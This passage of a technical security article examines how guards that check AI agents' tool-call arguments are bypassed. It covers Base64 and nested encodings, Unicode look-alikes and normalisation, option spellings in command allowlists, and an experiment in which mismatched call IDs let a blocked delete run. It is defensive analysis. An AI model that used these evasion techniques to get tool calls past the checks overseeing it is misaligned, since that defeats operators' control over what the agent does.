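Paths and URLs account for 71 of the 253 bugs, or 28%. These are probably among the more harmful bugs, since unescaped output does damage only if a later program displays or interprets it. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine, and another followed a test path out of its folder.

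The path results depend heavily on manual review. In the first full run, all 100 path traversal reports came from the check on the argument and none from the check on opened files. A tool can return normally after receiving a hostile path without opening the file, for instance by replying that the file doesn't exist. The argument check would count that reply as a violation, and only a person reading the code or a record of opened files could correct the error. The researchers did this review themselves and had no outside group repeat it.

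The overall rate of about one tool in ten is probably too low for tools that run. Many of the 3,405 tools in the study never ran because they needed a password or a service that the test machine lacked. Each full run executed about 1,500 tools, and the 343 tools would be closer to a quarter of that number, although they come from several runs combined. The 118 servers are 43% of the 273 tested. But those 273 were the servers on which at least one tool returned successfully on hostile input, and all came from public GitHub repositories with ten or more stars, so neither percentage carries over to private or commercial servers.

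ToFu also missed 13 real bugs, which the researchers found when they switched on all 74 checks for every tool. Five were SSRF on a single JavaScript server, where the language model had picked a check that works only in Python. But with every check on, more than nine in ten of the extra reports on tools that ToFu hadn't already flagged were false.

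## Base64 and arguments that a later program decodes or runs

Percent-encoding usually leaves most of a word readable, but Base64 rewrites the whole value. The toy guard doesn't find "private" in `cHJpdmF0ZQ==`, and a person reading the log probably wouldn't either, yet any program that decodes the string recovers the word.

### How Base64 works

Base64 carries arbitrary data through systems built for plain text, such as e-mail. The internet standard is RFC 4648, which Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, wrote to settle differences between existing versions. It numbers 64 characters from 0 to 63: the capital letters, the small letters, the digits, the plus sign and the slash. A number in that range fits in six bits, while a letter of plain text takes eight. An encoder therefore takes three letters at a time, which makes 24 bits, and cuts them into four groups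 of six. For the word "tea" it goes like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | t, e, a |
| Their 8-bit codes | `01110100 01100101 01100001` |
| The same bits in groups of six | `011101 000110 010101 100001` |
| Each group as a number | 29, 6, 21, 33 |
| The characters with those numbers | `dGVh` |

If the text's length in bytes isn't a multiple of three, the encoder fills the last group with zero bits and adds equals signs until the output's length is a multiple of four characters. For example, "te" becomes `dGU=`. Base64 uses no key, so anyone can decode it. Josefsson mentions users who revealed their passwords in a bug report because they didn't know this.

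Because the encoder works in threes, the same word comes out differently depending on where it starts.

| Text | Base64 |
|---|---|
| `private` | `cHJpdmF0ZQ==` |
| `/private` | `L3ByaXZhdGU=` |
| `./private` | `Li9wcml2YXRl` |

No two of these encodings share a pair of neighbouring letters. A filter could search for all three forms, leaving out the characters at the ends that depend on the surrounding text, but this would cover only one layer of encoding in one alphabet.

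### Why a guard can't simply decode first

Alternatively, a guard can decode the argument and search the result, but nothing in a string marks it as Base64. The word "test" has four characters, all in the Base64 alphabet, so it is valid Base64 for three bytes that aren't readable text. `sales/spring` is also valid, since it has twelve characters and the slash belongs to the alphabet. Replacing every decodable argument with its decoded form would corrupt ordinary values, so the guard has to keep the original and check both.

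A validator could ignore decoded results that aren't readable, but it would still mistake some ordinary words for encoded text and miss some text that is encoded. For example, the word "file" decodes to the printable characters `~)^`, while text that was compressed before encoding decodes to unreadable bytes.

Decoders also disagree about what counts as Base64. RFC 4648 defines a second alphabet for URLs and file names, base64url, which has a hyphen and an underscore in place of the plus sign and the slash. Some formats leave out the padding. The standard tells decoders to reject characters outside the alphabet, but lets the specification for a particular use say otherwise, and MIME, the format of e-mail messages, tells them to skip such characters. Here is how the standard decoders of three languages treat small variations at their default settings:

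| Input | What is unusual | Python `b64decode` | Node.js `Buffer` | Go `StdEncoding` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dGU=` | Nothing | te | te | te |
| `dGU` | No padding | Error | te | Error |
| `dG U=` | A space | te | te | Error |
| `b2s_` | URL alphabet | Error | ok? | Error |
| `dGV=` | Last letter changed | te | te | te |

Spare bits explain the last row. "te" has 16 bits, and three Base64 characters hold 18, so two bits are left over. Encoders must set these bits to zero, but decoders may ignore them, and all three do. `dGU=`, `dGV=`, `dGW=` and `dGX=` therefore all decode to "te". *A Base64 Surprise* (cendyne.dev, 2022) records that this still surprises programmers. Josefsson warns that both spare bits and skipped characters can make string comparisons fail. A denylist of encoded values is therefore easy to evade, even if the later program decodes only once.

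A strict decoder in the guard doesn't necessarily help. If the guard uses Go and the executor uses Node.js, the guard fails to decode `dGU`, treats it as not being Base64, and lets it through, and the executor then decodes it without an error. Strict decoding is safe only if the guard rejects whatever it can't decode, which is practical only for arguments that are supposed to be Base64. Tools made for security analysts can fail in the same way. DShield's *Decoding Corrupt BASE64 Strings* describes a string that a dedicated decoding tool couldn't handle because its length wasn't a multiple of four.

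### Encodings inside encodings

The security company Imperva reports that attackers also encode values more than once, sometimes a few dozen times. It adds in *The Catch 22 of Base64* that security products often decode Base64 before they analyse traffic, and that encoding the same text repeatedly has no practical purpose.

Base64 on its own is easy to decode, even when it is nested many layers deep. Each layer makes the text a third longer, so 24 layers make it about a thousand times longer. A limit on argument length therefore also limits nesting. With the repaired schema's `maxLength` of 40, the word "private" fits inside at most four layers. Decoding also takes little computation. Each step leaves three quarters of the previous text, so removing every layer means processing at most about four times the length of the encoded argument in total.

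A value that mixes encodings, such as Base64 inside percent-encoding inside hexadecimal, is harder to check because the guard has to try different decoding sequences unless the order is specified. With four decoders and five layers there are 1,024 sequences, although most fail after a step or two. If one of the decoders decompresses data, a short argument can also expand into an enormous one. However many decoders the guard has, a later program could still use a format that none of them handles.

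### Mail filters and mail programs

Mail filters have had this problem for decades. Email attachments are usually encoded in Base64. A filter on the mail server (the guard) decodes and scans the attachment, and the recipient's mail program (the executor) later decodes it again with different code.

Virus Bulletin's *MIME tricks beat email virus scanners* (2006) describes an early test in which someone altered the encoding of EICAR, a harmless file that virus scanners flag so that people can test them. Some products still recognised it, one reported that it couldn't scan the message, and the rest let it through, although Outlook and many other mail programs would reassemble the file correctly. Further encoding led to more misses. Whether the trick would work with real malware was unclear at the time.

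In 2024 Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched for such gaps more systematically. According to Black Hat's *Inbox Invasion* (2025), the summary of their conference talk, they built a testing method called MIMEminer and used it on 16 detectors from e-mail services such as Gmail and iCloud, and on 7 mail programs such as Outlook and Thunderbird. They found 19 new ways to get an attachment past a detector. Together, these affected every service and program tested. Google, Apple and Tencent were among those who acknowledged the reports. The 19 are methods, not successful attempts, so the figure doesn't show how likely a given message is to get past a given service.

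*Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers*, a smaller study by Andarzian, Meyers and Poll, gives a better idea of those odds. The researchers compared four open-source programs: the mail server Postfix, the spam filter SpamAssassin, the virus scanner ClamAV and the mail program Evolution. They gave all four programs messages generated by two fuzzers and recorded where the others' output differed from Evolution's. One fuzzer produced 448 distinct messages for which the programs' output differed, and the other produced 349. The researchers traced these differences to 15 causes.

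One cause was plain Base64 spread over several lines. Evolution decoded each line separately, SpamAssassin decoded only the first, and ClamAV decoded all of them as one block. Another was a message whose two headers named different encodings. Evolution followed one header and SpamAssassin the other, much as JSON parsers differ in which copy of a repeated key they use.

The researchers then built messages around each cause, using EICAR and a similar test text for spam filters, and sent them through a complete mail system. Three of the 15 causes let the spam text past SpamAssassin, one of them only for people who read their mail in Evolution. None let EICAR past ClamAV, although the file was unsuitable for testing three of the causes. Most disagreements therefore did no harm, as with the JSON parsers. The conflicting headers worked against SpamAssassin but not against ClamAV, because ClamAV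 tries Base64 decoding whatever the headers say.

Chen, one of the MIMEminer researchers, has since made this approach a general rule in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026), an individual proposal to the internet's standards body that expired in September. He recommends that a gateway read each message at least twice, once strictly and once as tolerantly as common mail programs do, and scan every attachment that appears in either reading. If the readings differ, the gateway normally quarantines the message even when the scan finds nothing. Because this multiplies the work, the gateway also sets hard limits on nesting, output size and time, and holds back any message that exceeds them.

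Chen also says that a scanner must not stop decoding when it meets a character outside the Base64 alphabet. MIME tells decoders to skip such characters, so a scanner that stopped would examine less data than the recipient can open.

A guard for tool calls has less information to work with than a mail filter. An email's header gives its encoding, though sometimes incorrectly, and the mail programs in common use are few enough to test. A tool argument is usually just a string. A tool's author can use the JSON Schema keyword `contentEncoding` to mark a string as Base64, but the keyword is another annotation, so a validator doesn't have to decode the string. The guard's author can still have the guard decode that argument exactly once and refuse the call if decoding fails.

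### When the argument is a program

An argument that is a shell command, a database query or a Python script doesn't have to contain a forbidden word in any encoding, because it can build the word while it runs. In Python, `"pri" + "vate"` and `"etavirp"[::-1]`, which reverses a string, both produce "private". A guard could be extended to recognise both expressions, but the script could also take the letters from a calculation, a file or a web page. If they come from a web page, the word may not exist anywhere on the machine when the guard checks the argument.

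A guard that analyses the script can't close this gap completely either. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a script will open the `private` folder. If we add a line that opens the folder to the end of a script that never touches it, the new script opens the folder only if the original part finishes. The checker's answer would therefore also show whether the original script finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can determine this for every script, so the checker can't exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

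This rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every script, but a guard can still refuse any script it can't analyze, although it will then refuse some harmless ones. A tool can also accept a much weaker language. If it takes only arithmetic on named columns, for instance, a guard can work out everything an argument could do. For a general-purpose language, though, no list of decodings or forbidden words will be complete, so the protection has to come from limiting what the executor can reach.

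### Command lists in Flowise and Upsonic

A common compromise is to let users pick a program from a short list and supply the options themselves. Flowise, an open-source tool for assembling AI agents, did this for MCP servers. Many MCP servers run as programs on the same machine as the client, which starts them with a command and exchanges messages with them through standard input and output (stdio). Flowise users could enter the command and its arguments in a settings form, so the risky value came from a person with an account, not from a model's tool call.

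Flowise had a list of permitted programs, a check for shell injection and a check for access to local files. A logged-in user could still run any command, according to GitHub's *Flowise* (2026), the project's advisory of 16 April. The list included `npx`, which fetches JavaScript packages and runs them. OSV's *CVE-2026-40933*, which gives Flowise 3.1.0 as the repaired version, describes an `npx` option that makes the program treat the next argument as a command, so an ordinary string could run as code.

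Obsidian Security, which reported the vulnerability separately from the discoverer of that option, argues that attackers needed no trick. `npx` will download and run a package published by anyone, and Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* describes this as the capability Flowise meant to offer. A September 2025 advisory, GitLab's *Flowise has unsandboxed remote code execution via Custom MCP*, had already noted that the feature exists to execute system commands. Obsidian Security recommended isolating these servers or turning the feature off by default. Flowise then added a check on the options.

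| Fixed in | What the checks had missed |
|---|---|
| 3.1.0 | An option that makes a permitted program treat its argument as a command |
| 3.1.2 | The long spelling of an option whose short spelling the list blocked, a subcommand of another program, and a gap in the pattern for local files |
| 3.1.3 | Environment variables, which are settings passed alongside a command, and the folder in which a program starts |

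In May, GitLab's *Flowise has an MCP Security Bypass that Enables RCE* (2026) announced three further bypasses and linked to release 3.1.2. Lutra Security's *Flowise* (2026) reproduces a public record from June that gives the details in the second row. The blocked option had two spellings with the same meaning, so the denylist failed for the same reason as one that lists a path in only one encoding. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73601* describes the faults in the third row, which apply only where an administrator has enabled stdio servers.

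Upsonic, a framework for building agents, had a similar list. It allowed `npm` and `npx`, which both accept options that run arbitrary commands, according to *CVE-2026-30625* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The entry rates the fault's severity in version 0.71.6 at 9.8 out of 10. The change it records in 0.72.0 is a warning that stdio servers can execute commands directly on the machine. The warning may help whoever configures Upsonic, but it doesn't stop someone who can already submit a task from exploiting the fault.

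Allowlists are usually preferable, but these cases show that an allowlist of program names restricts little if it includes a program whose job is to run other code. Once Flowise permitted `npx`, safety then depended on the check on its options, which was a denylist. A safer allowlist contains complete commands with fixed options. A user or model chooses a short name such as `reports` or `calendar`, which a schema can restrict with `enum`, and the operator's configuration supplies the rest. Users then lose the freedom to add any server they want, which was presumably why Flowise offered the feature.

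### What limited decoding is worth

Decoding is still useful, because much of what a guard should catch comes from people or models who aren't trying to hide anything. For example, a mail tool may require its attachments in Base64, and a model may attach a confidential file by mistake. A filter for confidential data will detect the file if it decodes that argument once, but not if it searches only the plain text.

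Decoding also catches attackers who make little effort. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found Base64 in 120 phishing e-mails, or 31% of those it analysed, and suggests that the senders wanted to get past simple filters that don't decode it, although decoding is easy for a capable filter. The figure probably overstates deliberate evasion, since e-mail also uses Base64 for images and for text in many languages. Repeated encoding is a stronger sign of evasion. If Imperva is right that nobody needs it for legitimate purposes, a guard can reasonably refuse an argument that is still Base64 after two or three decodings, even without knowing what is inside.

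A rule that treats a single layer of Base64 as suspicious does much worse. SpamAssassin once had a rule against email text encoded in Base64, and its bug report 4687 describes how the rule penalised ordinary mail from people who had installed Outlook on a Chinese version of Windows. The proposed patch made an exception for the Chinese character set used in those emails. A guard for MCP traffic could make the same mistake, because clients must use Base64 for any header value that isn't plain ASCII.

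False alarms also depend on what the guard searches for. Decoded images and compressed files look nearly random, and a seven-letter word almost never appears in random bytes. A three-character pattern such as `../` appears about once in 16.8 million positions, so a search of one-megabyte attachments would wrongly flag roughly 6% of them. For short patterns, it makes sense to search only decoded data that is readable text.

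A guard could therefore decode two or three layers with a few common decoders, under fixed limits on time and output size, and use any match as grounds for refusal. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, and shouldn't lead the guard to permit a call it would otherwise have refused.

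## Unicode look-alikes and characters that change after the check

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number called a code point, allows changes that are much harder to see than the obvious gibberish Base64 produces. A file name can look identical on screen to a name on a denylist but contain different code points. A name that looks slightly odd can also open the forbidden file if a later program replaces the odd characters with ordinary ones.

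### Four ways for two strings to match

**Canonical equivalence** links different code sequences for the same character, such as the two ways of writing é, or the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), such sequences should always look and behave alike. A program removes the difference by converting text to a form called NFC. The conversion takes every character apart, puts the accents in a fixed order, and rejoins the pieces where Unicode has a single code point for them.

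**Compatibility equivalence** is looser and also matches characters that represent the same letter or digit but look different, such as ① and 1, or the full-width letters used in East Asian typography and ordinary letters. Its normalization form is NFKC.

**Case folding** removes differences in letter case, so that `Spring` matches `spring`. Most letters fold to a single lower-case letter, but the German ß folds to `ss`. Programs that use plain lower-casing or upper-casing instead can disagree about ß, because lower-casing leaves it unchanged and upper-casing turns it into `SS`. *Let's talk about usernames* points out that whether StraßburgJoe and StrassburgJoe are the same user often depends on which of the two a program uses.

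**Visual confusability** concerns what a reader sees. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Technical Standard 39, comes with a table that assigns look-alike characters a common representative. A program uses it to compute a "skeleton" for each string:

1. Split accented characters into letters and accents.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its representative from the table.
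4. Split accented characters again, in case the table introduced any.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. Text that contains Hebrew or Arabic needs an extra first step that puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

The table below applies each test on its own to five harmless strings.

| String | Compared with | NFC | NFKC | Case folding | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
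| `café`, with a separate accent | `café`, with a single é | Match | Match | No match | Match |
| `report①` | `report1` | No match | Match | No match | No match |
| `Straße` | `strasse` | No match | No match | Match | No match |
| `ѕсоре`, in Cyrillic letters | `scope`, in Latin letters | No match | No match | No match | Match |
| `spring`, with an invisible character after the r | `spring` | No match | No match | No match | Match |

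No single test finds all five matches. NFKC keeps Cyrillic letters distinct from Latin ones and doesn't remove the invisible character, here a zero-width non-joiner, which controls how neighbouring letters connect.

### Whether the name reaches the forbidden file

If the guard for `read_report` refuses the name `private.txt` and a call arrives with a different first letter in that name, the result depends on the executor.

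| First letter | Guard's exact comparison | Executor compares code points | Executor applies NFKC first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic р | Allows | No such file | No such file |
| Full-width ｐ | Allows | No such file | Opens `private.txt` |

The Cyrillic name gets past the denylist but doesn't reach the blocked file, because the file system treats it as the name of another file. The full-width name is dangerous only with the executor in the last column, since NFKC turns its first letter into an ordinary p after the guard has finished. *Is Unicode Safe?* describes the same sequence in a program that converts full-width characters after checking the input and before passing it to the database. The conversion should happen before the check, but the programmer who wrote the check may not know about the conversion.

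So a denylist doesn't need to catch every look-alike. Look-alikes are dangerous where a person or program matches names by appearance. The Unicode Consortium observes that a machine can easily distinguish two character sequences that a person may find very hard to tell apart. If a confirmation window shows a mail tool's recipient with one Cyrillic letter in the domain, the user may mistake it for a familiar company's address and click "allow". Because the executor compares names exactly, the mail then goes to a different domain, which an attacker may own. An exact allowlist of domains would stop the mail, unless someone had copied the look-alike into the list.

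A language model that picks a tool by name could plausibly make the same mistake if two servers offered tools with look-alike names. Loose matching is another risk. A tool that opens the closest match to an unknown file name may open the real `private.txt` when given a look-alike.

Characters that control writing direction can mislead readers by changing the order in which text appears. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by paultendo, cites the Trojan Source attacks that Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson disclosed, which use these characters to display source code in a different order from the one the compiler processes. A confirmation window can counter this by showing the characters as visible codes.

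### Spotify's usernames, where the second pass changed the result

In June 2013 the music service Spotify described an attack from some years earlier. Spotify allows Unicode in usernames and reduces each name to a canonical one so that `BigBird` and `bigbird` can't belong to different people. A user wrote on the support forum that he and a friend could take over accounts. Spotify's forum manager challenged him to take over the manager's own account, and within minutes it had a new password.

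Using `bigbird` as an invented victim, Spotify explains the attack like this:

1. The attacker registers the name in small raised capitals. Spotify's canonical function turns it into `BIGBIRD`, in ordinary capitals. No account has that canonical name, so Spotify accepts the registration.
2. The attacker asks for a password reset. Spotify applies the function to the registered name once, gets `BIGBIRD` again, and mails a link to the attacker's own address.
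3. The attacker follows the link. Spotify now applies the function a second time, to `BIGBIRD`, and gets `bigbird`. It sets the new password on the victim's account.

A two-step function in Python is enough to reproduce the fault:

```python
import unicodedata

def canonical(name):
    return unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", name.lower())

once = canonical("ᴿeport")    # "Report"
twice = canonical(once)       # "report"
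```

The raised ᴿ has no lower-case form, so `lower` doesn't change it. NFKC then turns it into an ordinary R, which stays upper-case because `lower` has already run. Running NFKC first fixes this example.

Spotify's function came from Twisted, a Python networking framework, and followed a draft standard for usernames in the chat protocol XMPP. Under the draft, applying the function again should change nothing, but the draft covers only the characters in Unicode 3.2, which don't include the raised capitals. Under Python 2.4, Twisted's function raised an error when it received one of these capitals. A change to a module in Python 2.5's standard library removed that error. Upgrading Python was therefore enough to introduce the vulnerability, even if nobody changed the username code. Twisted fixed its function in version 11.0.0.

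Spotify closed registration for a few hours, then reopened it for names that were already in canonical form. This was safe, but it ruled out any name with a capital letter. The final fix calls the old function twice and rejects the name if the two results differ. Replacing the function would have taken a lot of work, because several databases already contained the names it had produced.

The toy guard would fail in the same way if it used this `canonical` function. For a path that starts with a raised ᴾ, one pass produces `Private`, which doesn't contain the lower-case word on the denylist. If the executor applies the function again to that result, it gets `private`.

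### Git's protected folder and the rules of the file system

Git stores a project's settings in a folder called `.git`, and some of those settings can make Git run commands. Git therefore blocks projects from containing files under that name, because anyone who copied such a project would receive a stranger's settings. Until December 2014, it blocked only the exact spelling `.git`.

That was enough on a typical Linux machine, where `.Git` and `.git` are different folders. On Windows and Macs they are normally the same folder, so a project could include a file at `.Git/config`, and copying the project would overwrite the real settings. Hamano (2014), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*, lists two more spellings with this effect. Windows can give a file a second, shorter name that leads to the same place. HFS+, the usual Mac file system at the time, ignored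 certain invisible characters, so it treated `.git` with one of them in the middle as `.git`. Hamano credits two Mercurial developers with finding the fault, which became CVE-2014-9390.

The check had to follow the file system's own rules, because normalising to NFC or NFKC would have kept the invisible character that HFS+ skips. Apple published those rules as a large table, but Git didn't copy it. King (2014) explains in *utf8* that comparing two arbitrary names as HFS+ does would need the whole table, whereas Git only had to recognise one name. No unusual character folds to any of the letters in `.git`, so skipping the invisible characters and ignoring letter case was enough.

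Even this short function needed a correction five days after the release. Git's lower-casing routine kept only the last two hexadecimal digits of each code point. Ň is 0147 and G is 47, so the function treated Ň as a G. King (2014), in *[PATCH] is_hfs_dotgit*, calls the match "over-eager". The mistake could make Git refuse a harmless name, but it couldn't make Git accept a forbidden one.

Git's developers also had to decide which machines should run the check. A Linux server can safely store a project with a `.Git` folder, and the damage occurs when someone copies the project to a Mac. GitHub's *Vulnerability announced* (2014) says that the company's servers were not directly affected, but GitHub began to block such projects on upload and scanned everything it already hosted. The new version of Git also lets a server on any platform reject them. A guard for tool calls is often in a similar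 position to GitHub's servers. If the guard runs on Linux and the MCP server runs on a colleague's Mac, the Mac's file system determines which names are the same.

Letter case still causes this kind of fault, and an AI code editor had one in its protection of sensitive files, listed as CVE-2025-59944.

### ß and ss in node-tar

The file systems of current Macs produced a similar fault in node-tar, a JavaScript library that unpacks tar archives. The library can unpack several files at once, but it must not do this with two entries for the same path, since one could replace the file while the other was still being written. It therefore reserves each path before working on it and makes any other entry for that path wait.

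node-tar 7.5.3 checked whether two paths were the same by splitting accented characters into letters and accents (a form called NFD), then converting the result to lower case. This matches `Café` and `café`, whether the `é` is stored as one character or as a letter plus an accent. It doesn't match `ß` and `ss`, which APFS, Apple's current file system, treats as equal.

Illuminati (2026), in *Race Condition in node-tar Path Reservations via Unicode Ligature Collisions*, demonstrates the collision with two ordinary commands. The first creates a file whose name ends in `ss`, and the second creates one whose name ends in `ß`. The folder then contains one file, with the first file's name and the second file's length. When an archive contains such a pair, node-tar reserves the two paths separately and may process both entries at the same time. If one of them is a symbolic link, an attacker who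 wins the race can overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. MITRE's *node-tar has Race Condition in Path Reservations via Unicode Ligature Collisions* (2026), the catalogue record of 20 January, rates the fault 8.8 out of 10 and lists 7.5.4 as the fixed version.

The record lists NFD as the cause and describes the fix as a change to a form that matches the file system, "e.g., `NFKD`" (the same as NFKC, but with accents left separate), followed by lower-casing and then upper-casing. NFKD alone wouldn't have been enough, because it also leaves ß unchanged. An earlier repair, in node-tar 6.1.9, already used NFKD to compare paths, according to npm, the registry that distributes the library. Upper-casing makes the two names match by turning both into `SS`. The library has to lower-case first because upper-casing leaves the rare German capital ẞ unchanged. Lower-casing reduces it to ß, which upper-casing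 can then turn into `SS`.

On Windows, node-tar gives every entry the same reservation, so it unpacks them one at a time. This is slower, but it is safe even if the file system treats two names as equal in a way the programmer didn't know about. Users who can't upgrade can skip symbolic links when they unpack an archive, as npm already does.

### PHP on Windows and the hyphen that wasn't there

In an old way of running the web programming language PHP, called CGI mode, the web server starts PHP as a separate program for each request and can put part of the web address on its command line. A flaw found in 2012, CVE-2012-1823, let visitors send PHP options in a web address and run code on the server. PHP's command-line options begin with a hyphen, so its developers added a check for text that begins with one.

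Twelve years later, the security firm DEVCORE found a way around the check on Windows. Many Windows programs still use older character sets, called code pages, which have far fewer characters than Unicode. When a code page lacks a character, Windows may substitute a similar one, a behaviour called "Best-Fit". On Western European systems, for example, the infinity sign can become the digit 8. According to SonicWall's *Windows PHP Servers in CGI Mode Vulnerable to Exploitation (CVE-2024-4577)*, the new attack used a soft hyphen, a character that marks where a word may break at the end of a line. The check examined unconverted text, so it found no ordinary hyphen. In the command line, Windows replaced the soft hyphen with an ordinary one, which PHP read as the start of an option.

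The 2012 check was correct for the text it examined, and it protected PHP on other systems. According to DEVCORE's *Security Alert* (2024), the PHP team hadn't noticed the Windows feature. An attacker needed no account to run code on the server, and the default Windows installation of XAMPP, a popular package of web software, was vulnerable. DEVCORE reported the fault on 7 May 2024. PHP's developers went through two versions of a fix before releasing it on 6 June in PHP 8.3.8, 8.2.20 and 8.1.29.

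None of the four relations covers this substitution. NFC, NFKC and case folding leave a soft hyphen unchanged, and a skeleton drops it as an invisible character. A guard that applied all four and then looked for a leading hyphen would still have missed it. The mapping from soft hyphen to hyphen exists only in a Windows conversion table, which depends on the machine's language settings. DEVCORE confirmed the attack on systems set to Japanese and to traditional and simplified Chinese. It couldn't rule out other routes for English, Korean and Western European settings.

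For administrators who couldn't upgrade, DEVCORE published a web server rule that blocks requests beginning with the soft hyphen. DEVCORE warns that the rule is temporary and covers only the three confirmed settings. The rule is a denylist with one entry, and another code page might turn a different character into a hyphen. In the long term, DEVCORE recommends leaving CGI mode so that text from a visitor never reaches a command line.

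### What normalisation costs

Since a later program may convert characters, a guard could apply every available conversion before it compares anything. Each of them has a price.

NFKC changes what some text means. It removes superscripts, so 2⁵ becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to upper-casing, which is useful for finding a core meaning but unsuitable as a general clean-up. A guard that forwards the converted arguments could silently alter a formula in a document. NFKC can also create punctuation. The single character ℅ ("care of") becomes `c/o`, which contains an ordinary slash, so a guard that checks file names for slashes has to check them after the conversion.

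Experts disagree about NFKC even for usernames. *Let's talk about usernames* recommends it for all of them. The IETF's *RFC 8265*, the internet standard for preparing usernames and passwords, warns that in almost all protocols it would be dangerous to treat a superscript 1 as a plain 1, because an attacker could then impersonate `user1`. Both positions are reasonable, because a false match at registration makes the program reject a new name, while one at login may let the wrong person in. This suggests that a guard should use broad comparison when a match leads to refusal and exact comparison when a match leads to permission.

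Skeletons match far more strings than NFKC does, and many of the extra matches are harmless. The Russian word сор, which means litter, has the same skeleton as the English word "cop". Two English words can also match. The look-alike table replaces m with rn, so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that a search for strings with a look-alike in another script is likely to flag many legitimate names in Latin and Cyrillic, and it suggests also using context. For example, a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is normal in a Cyrillic web address but suspicious in front of `.com`.

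Deleting invisible characters from every argument would also corrupt some correctly spelled words. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, a Persian word means "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka looks wrong without a similar character. It is safer to delete these characters only from the copy that the guard compares, and to refuse the call if that copy matches a forbidden name.

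A guard can't simply combine the two conversions either, because for some characters the result depends on which one it applies first. The long s of old printing (ſ) becomes s under NFKC, while the look-alike table maps it to f, which it resembles more closely. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo counts 31 such conflicts in a table of about 6,565 characters.

Joining strings can also undo normalisation. If one string ends in e and the next begins with a combining accent, both may be in NFC while the joined string is not. An executor that builds a path from several arguments needs to normalise the whole path, even if the guard has normalised each argument.

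The Unicode Consortium published look-alike data with *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) in September 2025 and a new version in August 2026. Skeletons can differ between versions, so a guard that stores them has to recompute them after every update, and two programs can exchange them only if they use the same version of the data.

NFC and NFKC are much more stable. Since Unicode 4.1, each gives the same result for a string in any two versions that both include all its characters. This guarantee doesn't cover code points not yet assigned to a character. A program with old tables leaves such a code point unchanged, but a newer program may convert it to something else, so a guard and an executor with different versions of Python can disagree about the same name. A guard can prevent this by rejecting any code point that its own tables don't list, much as Twisted's function did before the Python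 upgrade.

For an argument like `path`, an operator can avoid nearly all of these problems by allowing only ASCII, the 128 characters of basic English text, which every normalisation form leaves unchanged. Letter case and Windows aliases can still cause problems within ASCII, but the lower-case pattern in the repaired schema excludes those too. An ASCII-only rule is a problem for anyone whose files have names in Persian, Russian or German. Spotify considered such a limit unattractive for a service with users around the world, and kept Unicode usernames even though it expected them to cause more trouble.

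## What the cases share and what a safe canonical form requires

In most of the cases so far, a program either converted the value after the guard checked it or worked from a different copy. An ASCII-only rule works for `path` because it leaves later programs almost nothing to convert.

| Case | What the guard examined | What the executor used | Step that changed the meaning | What the fix changed |
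|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n's array | An array, compared with forbidden strings | The string inside the array | JavaScript turned the array into a property name | Added a type check at run time |
| MCP's Go SDK | Fields named exactly `method` | A field named `Method` | Go's decoder ignored letter case | Replaced the decoder |
| Envoy AI Gateway | The tool under `name` | The tool under `Name` | The gateway merged the two fields and rewrote the message | Exact matching of names, on the advisory's advice |
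| agentgateway's size limit | The start of a long body | The whole body | The gateway shortened the policy's copy | Made the body unavailable to policies when it is too long |
| FastMCP | The name of the tool | An address outside the tool's prefix | A library resolved dot segments in the finished path | Encoding of each value first, on the advisory's advice |
| Spotify | A username converted once | The username converted twice | The second conversion | Refused names that change on the second pass |
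| Git | Folders spelled exactly `.git` | Any spelling the file system treats as `.git` | The file system ignored case and some invisible characters | Made the check follow the file system's rules |
| node-tar | Two different names | One file | The file system matched ß with ss | Compared names after lower-casing and upper-casing |
| Flowise's options | The short spelling of an option | The long spelling | The launched program treats both alike | Added the missing spelling |

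Some of the cases are much harder to repair than others. n8n's array needed only a type check, and so would any JSON argument of the wrong type.

In the Go SDK and the Envoy gateway, two parsers had to follow the same rule, but the choice of rule hardly matters. If both keep the first copy of a repeated key, or both keep the last, the guard checks the call that runs. Git and node-tar, however, had to copy the rules of Apple's file system because they couldn't change it.

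No one has a complete canonical form for Flowise's options or n8n's expressions, because a programming language offers unlimited ways to write the same operation. n8n's type check fixed the array bypass, but in July INCIBE recorded another bypass of the check on computed names, in the expression engine that n8n used by default.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sort such disagreements by parsing step: finding where the call ends, decoding the characters, building an object, assigning types, validating the fields, and binding the call to its ID. Binding can go wrong even when both programs read every argument identically. A model may return several calls at once, each with an ID that later links it to its result. The researchers wrote a response with two calls, one to read a file and one to delete another, and made five variants with repeated, swapped, missing, unknown or reordered IDs. Their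 guard identified calls by position and blocked the delete. Their executor looked calls up by ID, using three common lookup rules in turn, and the delete ran in 10 of the 18 runs. They wrote the guard and the lookup rules themselves, so the result doesn't show that deployed systems have this fault. But it does mean that a canonical form has to cover the whole call, including the tool's name and the ID.

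### Checking in the wrong order

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has two entries for validating input too early. *CWE-179* describes a program that validates an input and then modifies it, so that the dangerous value appears only after the check. *CWE-180* is the narrower case in which the modification is canonicalisation.

The example for CWE-180 is a Java program that accepts a path if it starts with `/safe_dir/` and then converts it to canonical form. A path that starts with that folder and then leaves it with `..` passes the test. The repaired program computes the canonical path before testing it, but computes it again for the return value. The two results can differ if someone changes a symbolic link in between, so computing the path once and reusing the result is safer.

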